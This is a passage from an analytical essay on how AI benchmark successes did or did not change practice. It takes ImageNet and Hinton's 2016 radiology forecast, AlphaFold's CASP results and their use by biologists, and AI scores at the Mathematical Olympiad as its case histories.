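Other researchers quickly adopted AlexNet's approach. In 2013, 24 teams entered the contest, more than in the previous three contests combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks, the type that had won in 2012. In 2014, 36 teams entered, and almost all of them used these networks.

All of this happened before any program had passed the trained annotator. Researchers changed methods because AlexNet beat rival programs by ten points, and the human baseline played no part. The only human baseline AlexNet passed was that of AI Impacts' five volunteers, which nobody had measured at the time.

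Some of the change would have happened without the contest. Convolutional networks date from the 1980s, and by 2012 they had already matched people at recognising handwritten digits and traffic signs. Researchers would probably have found out within a few years that they worked on ordinary photographs too.

AlexNet was a sign that neural networks had become practical, and the contest very likely sped up the field's response. The contest supplied the training photographs, and Russakovsky and colleagues argue that the breakthroughs would never have been possible with a smaller collection. Every team had the same training images and was scored against the same secret labels, so specialists in the older methods couldn't attribute the result to an easier test. Several teams in 2013 and 2014 named the Toronto group's paper as the basis of their entries.

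Investment followed as well. In March 2013 Google bought the small company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had founded. The company had no product to sell, so the founders' recent results were very likely the reason. The far larger sums that companies spent on neural networks later in the decade are harder to attribute to ImageNet, because by then the same methods were also improving speech recognition and translation.

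### Hinton's forecast

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would outperform radiologists within five years. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." He also compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who is "already over the edge of the cliff but hasn't yet looked down".

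The economist Joshua Gans was there and found the argument compelling. He recalls that Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, two other leading AI researchers, were on stage with Hinton and did not object. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. He considers the prediction, a claim about capability, to be within Hinton's expertise, but says the advice, which rests on a claim about impact, depended on much outside it.

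The advice followed from the prediction if reading images was the whole job. Specialist training in radiology takes about five years after medical school, so a doctor who started in 2016 would have finished just as machines were predicted to outperform radiologists. In their later book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors looked at radiologists' other work and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take, using images during procedures and overruling the machine.

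### CheXNet

A year later, a report that a network had outperformed radiologists seemed to support Hinton. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) took a network that others had trained on ImageNet and trained it further on nearly 100,000 chest X-rays to recognise pneumonia. They then compared it with four Stanford University radiologists, who had 4 to 28 years of experience, on 420 new X-rays.

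These X-rays came without confirmed diagnoses, so Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each of the five readers (four radiologists and CheXNet) against each of the others, treating the other reader's labels as the truth, and averaged the results. They used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of a reader's pneumonia labels that the other reader shared and the share of the other reader's pneumonia cases that the first reader also marked. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.005 to 0.084, only just excluded zero. One radiologist scored higher than CheXNet, at 0.442.

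The comparison measured how well each reader agreed with the others, and they did not agree very well. A score of 0.435 means roughly that a reader marked fewer than half of the cases a colleague had marked. CheXNet agreed with the radiologists slightly more than they agreed with one another, which is an achievement but doesn't show that it was right more often. The readers also saw only a front view and no patient history, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view.

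Later accounts left out these details. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, an otherwise careful article by the researcher Deena Mousa in Works in Progress, opens by stating that CheXNet detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

### What happened to radiologists

Companies have released many AI products for radiology, but hospitals have been slower to rely on them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 AI-enabled devices in September 2026, about 76% of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Works in Progress cites an estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all in 2024. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun trying or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

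American hospitals also kept training radiologists. In March 2026 they offered almost 1,480 training places in diagnostic and interventional radiology, 5% more than the year before, as Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reported. (Interventional radiologists use images to guide procedures such as unblocking an artery.) Nearly all of these places still fill, although 35 stayed empty in 2026, compared with one in 2022, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026).

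The empty places reflect a smaller pool of applicants. APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, reported 15.5% fewer applicants in diagnostic radiology than in 2023. Hinton's forecast may have discouraged some students, which would have made radiologists scarcer and helped to prove him wrong. A trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic that his words were consequential and that articles announcing the end of radiology filled the late 2010s. But the recent fall began seven years after he spoke, so it may well have other causes.

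Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In 2024 it was already 48% higher than in 2015, not adjusted for inflation. In May 2026 a recruitment site listed 7,469 open posts for radiologists, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has expanded its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

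Pay and vacancies are the most informative of these figures. The number of training places limits how many people can become radiologists, so the headcount could have held steady even if demand had weakened. But pay would then have fallen, or at least risen more slowly.

The shortage of radiologists is often confused with a shortage of imaging technologists, who operate the scanners. Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (November 2026) wrote in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than one would expect for its size. Technologists don't need a medical degree and don't interpret the images, so Hinton's forecast was not about them. Their shortage does suggest that demand for scans is strong.

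### Performance outside the test data

One explanation for radiologists' continued success is that the programs were never as good in hospitals as they were on tests. Works in Progress reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a program is used on images from another hospital, where the equipment and the way of recording cases may differ. Of the models whose number of test sites was reported in 2024, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. Test collections also tend to leave out blurred images and cases on which experts disagree, so they over-represent the cases that doctors already find easiest. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

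Most programs also look for a single finding in a single type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to help with a normal day's work. About 60% of the programs deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for a minority of the scans in American hospitals.

Mammography, X-ray screening for breast cancer, provides the longest record of what happens after good test results. In 1998, the FDA approved software to help doctors read mammograms, after trials in which doctors did better with it than without it. By 2010, doctors used it on about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics found that clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, doctors who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group without prompts found 68% in the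 same images. Many of the doctors with prompts seem to have assumed that an image without one was clear.

That software was primitive by current standards, and newer programs have done better. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* mentions a 2026 Swedish study in which women who had AI-assisted screening received fewer cancer diagnoses between screenings, which suggests that the screening missed fewer cancers. Evidence of this quality is rare. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025, researchers could link only 34 to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. In radiology the share was 0.3%, or about three devices.

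Doctors' test scores are also a doubtful guide to their work. Works in Progress describes a study of 27 mammogram readers whose accuracy on a standard test set had essentially no correlation with their accuracy on real patients. If that holds more widely, then when a program outscores radiologists on a test, the human score it beats is a poor measure of how well radiologists do their jobs.

### Time spent reading images

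A popular explanation is that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and doing other work.

The figure probably understates how exposed a typical radiologist is. A reader of Mousa's article objected that the total includes meals, as well as teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists don't do. That objection has become stronger, since half of American radiologists did no interventional work in 2023, up from a third in 2008, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026).

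Even if reading images takes only 36% of radiologists' time, that can explain why the profession survived but not why it grew. If programs had taken over all the reading and nothing else had changed, hospitals would have needed about a third fewer hours from radiologists. In practice, the programs have saved far less. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist who helped write the CheXNet paper, says detection programs can even slow radiologists down, because someone has to check every finding a program flags (quoted in Imaging Technology News, *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026).

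### Liability and regulation

American rules make it hard to remove the radiologist even where a program reads images well. Makers of software that assists a doctor mostly have to show the FDA that it performs as well as a product already on the market. Software that works without a doctor must also recognise and reject images it can't read reliably. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list went through the quicker of its approval routes.

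IDx-DR, which checks people with diabetes for eye disease, is one of the few programs permitted to work alone. It may examine only adults not already diagnosed with that disease. It needs two photographs of a set quality, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if glare or poor focus spoils them.

Money is another obstacle. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Medicare and Medicaid, the big public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. A hospital that replaced its radiologists would therefore lose income and take on a risk it couldn't insure.

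These rules are partly a response to the programs' weaknesses, so it is hard to say how much of the outcome they explain. A regulator who knows that accuracy can drop by 20 points in a new hospital has good reason to want a doctor present. If the rules were the main obstacle, hospitals would likely have been eager to adopt assistive programs, which the rules allow. The usage figures for 2024 and 2025 don't show that, so performance probably mattered as well. The rules may also change. In 2026 the FDA asked for comments on assessing the competence of medical software that uses generative AI, partly through benchmarks, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*.

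### Cheaper reading and growing demand

When something becomes cheaper or faster, people may want so much more of it that the total work increases. This happened in radiology when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. For patients sent home from an emergency department, the typical wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%, and Works in Progress reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

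This shows that demand for scans can absorb a big gain in productivity, but not that AI has brought one. A radiologist's time has become more expensive, which one would not expect if AI had already made reading scans cheap. An ageing population and wider health insurance, both of which Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions, explain the boom more simply, and they would have raised demand for radiologists even without CheXNet. The precedent from the 2000s matters more for the future, since it gives a reason to doubt that better programs will mean fewer radiologists.

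### Whether the forecast was wrong or early

In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie, *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, and said AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" (The Decoder).

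The argument that Hinton was early is strongest for his claim about what machines would be able to do. Smithsonian magazine concludes that he was right about machines matching or exceeding doctors' performance. This is true for particular findings. Langlotz gives the hypothetical example of a program that detects 95% of the nodules in a lung scan when radiologists detect 90%. But he adds that the radiologists would catch some of the 5% that the program missed, so the two together would detect more than either alone.

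Hinton's own outer limit was ten years, which ran out in late 2026. In the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, one commenter proposed testing the prediction by whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, leaving legal requirements aside. The products hospitals can buy do not pass this test, since most answer only one narrow question each. These products lag behind research because a company needs fresh approval each time it retrains a program, so the newest AI models may be closer to passing.

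Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was bad even if programs replace them in the 2030s. A doctor who ignored it and began training in 2017 would have finished around 2022 and entered one of the best-paid specialties in American medicine. If hospitals had taken the advice, they would now be short of roughly five years' worth of new radiologists, and patients would be waiting longer for results.

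### Radiology as a guide to other jobs

Gans treats radiology as a canary in a coal mine. A canary's death proves little, because it may have causes other than gas, but if the canary is alive, the air is probably safe. Radiology looked like the field most exposed to AI because its images are digital, its tasks are repetitive and its tests are clear, yet it is thriving. This makes Gans more confident that AI won't displace people elsewhere.

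The argument works only if radiologists are more vulnerable than other workers, and they are more vulnerable only in that their images suit neural networks unusually well. The law requires a licensed doctor for much of their work, public insurers pay for that doctor's reading, and malpractice insurers refuse to cover readings done without one. Translators and illustrators have none of these protections, so their customers can switch to a cheaper program if they prefer it.

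Works in Progress gives content moderation as an example of such unprotected work. Machines make 94% of the decisions about which posts break the rules at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. Mousa nevertheless thinks that many skilled jobs are more like radiology, with varied tasks, high stakes and demand that grows as prices fall. That seems plausible for much of medicine and law, where a licensed person has to sign the result, but much less so for work that a customer can check at a glance and throw away if it is bad.

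## Case history: protein structure prediction

In November 2020, the organisers of the CASP contest announced that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could determine many of them about as accurately as laboratory experiments do. DeepMind released AlphaFold in July 2021, and biologists took it up within months.

### What a protein structure is

A protein is a chain of usually several hundred small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, its *structure*, which largely determines what the protein does. HIV, for example, needs a protein called a protease to multiply. Once researchers knew the structure of the protease, they could design molecules to fit its binding site and block it. The United States approved the first of these drugs, saquinavir, in 1995.

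Researchers can easily read the order of a protein's amino acids from DNA, but its shape is much harder to determine. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, a team has to produce and purify the protein, grow crystals of it, fire X-rays at them and work out the shape from how the rays scatter. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, put the cost of one structure at about $100,000 to $300,000 and the time at months to years. Many attempts fail. An American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 produced published structures for fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins.

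*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that experimenters have published structures for about 130,000 different proteins since the early 1970s, while databases hold the amino acid sequences of hundreds of millions. In 1972 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued in his Nobel Prize speech that a protein's sequence should fully determine its structure. Computing the structure from the sequence became known as the protein folding problem.

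### How CASP scores a prediction

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, began in 1994 because researchers were reporting successes that their methods could not repeat. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) suggests that some researchers had "predicted" structures they already knew. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others therefore organised a test with secret answers. Every two years, laboratories supply the sequences of proteins whose structures they have solved but not made public, or are about to solve. Teams usually have three weeks to return their models. Independent assessors then compare the models, identified only by team number, with the experimental structures.

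Most CASP targets are also harder to predict than the average recently solved structure, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. A good score at CASP is therefore unlikely to exaggerate how well a program does on ordinary proteins.

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A computer lays the model over the experimental structure as closely as it can and checks one carbon atom in each amino acid. It finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and averages the four percentages:

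$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

A model scores 90 if 70% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 90% within 2 and all of them within 4. Lupas and colleagues, who were assessors in 2020, give a rough guide to the scale.

| GDT | Quality of the model |
|---|---|
| About 20 | Largely random |
| About 50 | Correct overall shape |
| About 70 | Correct overall and local shape |
| Above 80 | Details increasingly correct |
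| Above 95 | As accurate as a model built from experimental data |

The better-known threshold is 90, which Moult informally treats as competitive with experiment. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) explain its basis in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' account of the 2020 contest. Experiments contain errors, so even a perfect prediction would not score 100, and in earlier contests the trend for the easiest targets levelled off at about 90. The threshold is imprecise by a few points, but it has a practical meaning that the human scores on SQuAD and ImageNet lacked, because the differences that remain above it are about as large as the errors one expects from a laboratory.

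### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

Prediction programs get much of their information from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins from many species can reveal which pairs are close together. From 2000 to about 2014, the best programs got only about 20% of their most confident predictions of long-range contacts right. Better statistics raised this to just under 50% in 2016, and neural networks raised it to about 70% in 2018.

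DeepMind first entered the CASP competition in 2018. AlphaFold predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids and then searched for a shape that fitted them. It came first, and the best scores on hard targets rose that year from around 40 to over 60. But it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets, and Lupas and colleagues describe its performance as "more incremental than transformational".

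For 2020, DeepMind rebuilt the program. AlphaFold 2 is a single network that predicts the positions of the atoms from the sequence, so training could improve the final shape directly instead of the intermediate distances. It also estimates its own error for each amino acid. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reports a median GDT of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest. About two-thirds of the targets had a model above 90, and another team beat AlphaFold 2 on only four of the 96.

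The scores were so high that the assessors wondered about fraud. In August 2020, when they knew the team only as group 427, one of them said it was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory had X-ray data for a protein from a microbe's cell membrane but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, so nobody could have leaked the answer. The laboratory readily solved the structure using AlphaFold 2's model, which scored about 80. The next best models, which scored about 55, had the right overall shape but were too inaccurate to help.

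Some of AlphaFold 2's apparent errors may have been errors in the experimental structures. For one target with a very low score, the best models fitted the raw measurements better than the experimental structure did.

Accurate prediction would probably have arrived without DeepMind, though later. By 2020 other teams had clearly passed AlphaFold's 2018 performance, and in 2021 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's. But Baker's group already knew the outline of DeepMind's method, so its result doesn't show that anyone else would have reached that accuracy by 2021 without DeepMind.

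### The claim that the problem was solved

The word "solved" spread on 30 November 2020, the day of the announcement. CASP's press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), quoted the organiser Andriy Kryshtafovych as saying that the problem had been "largely solved for single proteins". A note to editors said that the targets did not include complexes, which consist of several proteins joined together. DeepMind called AlphaFold "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology" and credited that judgement to CASP's organisers. Later in its announcement, DeepMind listed open questions, including how proteins form complexes and how they interact with DNA and small molecules. MIT Technology Review's headline, *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020), mentioned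 none of these limits.

The organisers later settled on the wording "solved, at least for single, ordered, proteins". An ordered protein holds a stable shape, which many proteins or parts of proteins do not. Even this wording met two objections.

One objection was that AlphaFold 2 uses the sequences of related proteins, whereas a real protein folds without them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reply that on the hardest targets of 2020, accuracy did not fall when fewer related sequences were available. DeepMind's larger test did find some loss of accuracy with fewer than about 30 related sequences, although many of those predictions were still very good.

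The other objection was that AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without showing how the chain folds into it. Some biologists had thought that a protein must follow a specific path, since it has too many possible shapes to try them all. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider this a fallacy, because a protein's energy falls step by step as it folds, which guides it towards the final shape. They point out that researchers have designed many new proteins without planning a folding path, and that these proteins fold properly.

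Lupas and colleagues dismiss both objections as semantics if the problem is only to get from a sequence to a structure. They add that a sequence also determines the protein's folding path, how it moves and which partners it binds, all of which were outside AlphaFold 2's scope. If the problem includes these, they call the result a first step.

The organisers' claim was therefore about capability, and it was true as they worded it. It also came from the contest's referees, whereas IBM had made its own claims for Watson in medicine. But the limits matter a great deal for biology, because most proteins work together with other molecules and the 2020 contest showed little progress on complexes.

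### How biologists used the predictions

In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and, with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, opened a free database of about 365,000 predicted structures, covering almost all human proteins. A year later the database held 214 million, according to DeepMind's review *AlphaFold two years on* (2024). In the 1,247 papers that *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) examined, AlphaFold use began to climb around September 2021. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that 20.5% of the experimental structures deposited in 2024 came from papers that cited AlphaFold 2.

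In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction. Freiesleben and Zezulka call it the first Nobel Prize for research driven by a benchmark.

Google DeepMind (2025) states that more than 200,000 papers had used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. But the number comes from Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, who counted both papers that cite AlphaFold 2 and papers linked to it through a chain of citations. Only about 41,000 papers cited it directly, roughly 28,000 of them for their methods, and the rest of the 200,000 are connected to it only through other papers.

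#### Experiments continued

Hill and Stein examined 61,638 protein structures that laboratories deposited between 2017 and early 2024 and found no decline in output, which suggests that AlphaFold had not replaced experiments. Over 60% of the structures near the end of the period were based on data collected after AlphaFold's release, so scientists were not just finishing old projects.

Many experimenters used AlphaFold to help determine protein structures. Crystallographers usually interpret their X-ray data by starting from the known structure of a similar protein, a method called molecular replacement. Before 2021, they used it about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar known structure than for other proteins. By early 2024, the gap was under ten points, and over half of the molecular replacements for proteins with no similar known structure started from an AlphaFold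 prediction.

Researchers have good reasons to keep determining protein structures by experiment. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed very confidently were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while biologists often want to know its shape when a drug or another protein is attached. Specialists may also keep experimenting because they prefer the work they were trained to do, although leading journals still publish the results.

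#### Research moved towards less-studied proteins

Hill and Stein's most informative test concerns other research on proteins, such as work on what they do and how they cause disease. AlphaFold provided a great deal of new information about proteins without an experimental structure, but little about those that already had one. Hill and Stein therefore compared the growth of research on proteins that had a structure before July 2021 with growth for those that did not. They used 546,646 proteins and the papers that expert curators had linked to each. Both groups had followed similar trends until then. Afterwards, papers about previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers about solved ones, and the relative increase was 35% to 40% in 2024.

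Papers about unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that AlphaFold, rather than some other event in 2021, was the main reason obscure proteins drew more attention. The estimates describe a shift in attention, so they don't show that biologists published more in total. Attention to unsolved proteins also started from a low base, because solved proteins had been the subject of at least nine times as many papers per protein.

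Researchers disagree about whether experimenters also moved towards unfamiliar proteins. Sun and colleagues analysed 245,396 structures and found that the share of projects on proteins unlike any solved before had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. They found no such change among papers that did not cite AlphaFold.

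Mohnen and Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For a protein predicted with high confidence throughout, the rate of new experimental structures rose by 41%, and follow-up structures of proteins already solved rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and structures from new protein families became less common.

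The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a share can stop falling without rising. The papers differ mainly in what they assume would have happened without AlphaFold. Sun and colleagues assume that the earlier decline would have continued, while Mohnen and Gans use poorly predicted proteins as their comparison. Either assumption could be wrong. The decline might have ended anyway, and AlphaFold predicts some proteins better than others partly because biologists had already studied their relatives, although Mohnen and Gans adjust for this.

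Their 41% is also hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's steady total. Part of the difference may come from how they count structures. Laboratories often deposit the same protein many times with different compounds attached, and Hill and Stein count such a batch once.

#### Researchers who used AlphaFold

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology, and with those who built on other recent advances in the field. AlphaFold users submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than others in structural biology. They published only 2.5% more papers, about the same gain as for most of the other advances.

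The total could stay nearly steady despite users' higher rate. If users produced a fifth of all structures, and would have produced a third fewer without AlphaFold, AlphaFold would have raised the total by only about 7%. But Ampudia Vicente and Richardson make clear that the study can't show that AlphaFold caused the difference. Hill and Stein mention separate research in which the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, so its users would probably have been ahead anyway. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept control of the method and the report.

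### Effects on drug development

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein. Hill and Stein divide drug development into four stages. Researchers first establish that a protein matters in a disease, then look for molecules that bind to it and improve the best ones. Next they test for toxicity, largely in animals, and finally they run trials in people. Knowing the protein's structure helps mostly in the first two stages. The structure can suggest what the protein does, let researchers screen molecules by computer before making them, and show chemists how to improve the fit.

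Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years. If it takes 12 years, and one of those is spent finding the structure of the target protein, an instant prediction would shorten the process by about 8%. The saving would often be smaller, because biologists can study a protein's role in disease while others work on its structure, and it would be zero for a protein whose structure is already known. Regulators approved saquinavir six years after the structure of its target was determined, but they had created faster procedures because of the AIDS epidemic.

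A predicted structure could still help by making a new protein attractive as a drug target. Hill and Stein cite an American research programme's estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%. They looked for a shift towards new targets in ChEMBL, a public database of experiments that test whether molecules bind to proteins. In the three years after AlphaFold's release, they found no shift towards proteins whose structures were previously unsolved. Their estimate is imprecise, however, and the database misses much of the work drug companies do in private.

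Hill and Stein suspect that limited knowledge of the proteins' biology is now holding back drug research. Even when a company knows a protein's shape, it won't spend much on the protein without evidence that blocking it would help patients, and getting that evidence takes experiments in cells and animals. Papers linking disease to proteins whose structures were previously unsolved increased sharply in 2024, so more drug research may follow.

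The evidence from clinical and patent citations is slightly more favourable. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson report that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but that the researchers and laboratories using it saw no such gain. These papers and researchers were also 23% to 34% more likely to be cited in a patent, a similar increase to that for other recent advances. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* calls the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

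Drugs designed with AI have reached human trials, but that is not necessarily evidence about AlphaFold. A well-known example is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company had chosen the molecule by February 2021, five months before the AlphaFold database opened. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost a little, but the trial was too small to establish that the drug works.

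### Why biologists adopted AlphaFold so quickly

The obvious explanation is that CASP's task was work that scientists already wanted done. A predicted structure is useful to anyone studying the protein, whereas a chess move is useful only to someone playing chess. Biologists could use AlphaFold's predictions as they were, while IBM had to turn Watson into a different product first. Crystallographers could use the predictions in molecular replacement, a method they already relied on for most of their structures, and they solved three difficult CASP targets this way with models from the 2020 contest. The explanation also fits Go, where the people who quickly found a use for the programs were Go players.

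Predictions had to be accurate enough to use, even though the benchmark task matched biologists' work. AlphaFold had the same task in 2018, and biologists did not consider it good enough to replace experiments. For Lupas's membrane protein, a model scoring 80 solved the structure, while models scoring 55 were no help. The useful threshold for that protein was therefore well below the celebrated 90.

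One CASP category tests programs that judge which of several models of a protein is the most accurate, which biologists need to know. These programs looked usefully accurate in the contest, but they disagreed widely when CASP's participants used them in 2020 on models of ten proteins from the virus that causes Covid-19. Laboratories later solved two of the ten structures, and AlphaFold's models proved by far the most accurate. Only one of the programs had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one protein.

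Free access also mattered. Most biologists could not use AlphaFold 2 until DeepMind released it, and the papers followed the release rather than the benchmark result. If DeepMind had kept the program for its own drug research, the same score would have had far less effect on science.

Mistakes were also less harmful than in radiology. AlphaFold marks the low-confidence parts of a predicted structure, and a crystallographer can check the prediction against X-ray data before relying on it. A bad prediction may waste weeks of laboratory time, whereas a missed tumour can harm a patient. No regulator or insurer has to approve the use of AlphaFold, either.

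## Case history: mathematics from competitions to open problems

Along with their forecast of a computer chess champion, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" (quoted in Conversable Economist). If "important" means well known outside a single specialty, this prediction came true in May 2026, more than 58 years after its deadline. On a looser reading, it came true in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s.

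AI companies were competing for medals in a contest for school students shortly before their models began to solve well-known open problems.

### Why the Olympiad became a goal

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition for people under 20. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. A complete solution earns seven points, so the maximum is 42. The problems need no university mathematics, but contestants have to write proofs, and the graders mark the whole argument.

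The Olympiad suited AI researchers for some of the same reasons as chess. It puts programs and people on one scale, and the public understands a medal. It also has six new problems every year, so a model can't simply have memorised the solutions. A three-person team at OpenAI also wanted to use such problems to train a model to think by itself for hours and write proofs. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that the team set out to do this a few months before the 2025 contest and discussed how the work could help lead to AGI.

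### Silver, gold and full marks

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems. TBPN Digest (2025) gives their score as 28 points, enough for silver. But they worked under very different conditions from human contestants. HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* explains that people first had to translate every problem into a formal mathematical language by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved one problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof took three days to solve the other three.

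A year later Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Willison pointed out in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that they solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth, which is usually the hardest. Dawn reported that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score and said graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". About 10% of the human contestants won gold that year, and five of them had full marks.

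In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their models had scored 42, The Standard reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

### What people took the medals to show

In 2025, one expert thought that AI was less than a year from helping to solve open research problems, according to *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, a Reuters report in SCMP. Some mathematicians were more cautious. *AIs score top marks in mathematics* (Wilkins, 2025) reports their concern that the companies had disclosed little about how the models worked. The 2025 proofs were also harder to verify than those of 2024, because they were written in ordinary language rather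 than a formal one.

There was good reason to doubt that the medals were strong evidence of research ability. Every Olympiad problem already has a solution, and a talented teenager can find one in an afternoon using known methods. A researcher often doesn't know whether a statement is true, or whether anyone has yet invented the ideas needed to prove it.

The First Proof project built a test closer to research, in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but never posted online, and experts referee the AI systems' answers. The mathematician Terence Tao summarises the second batch in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). It tested four systems on ten problems. The systems used models available to the public in late May 2026. At least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions for seven of the problems. Computing costs ranged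 from tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

The best single model solved six of the ten problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) concluded that AI had not matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. But the human score was guaranteed to be ten out of ten, because each contributor had already solved the problem they submitted. The problems also came from many fields, and probably very few mathematicians could solve six of them alone.

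### The research results of 2026

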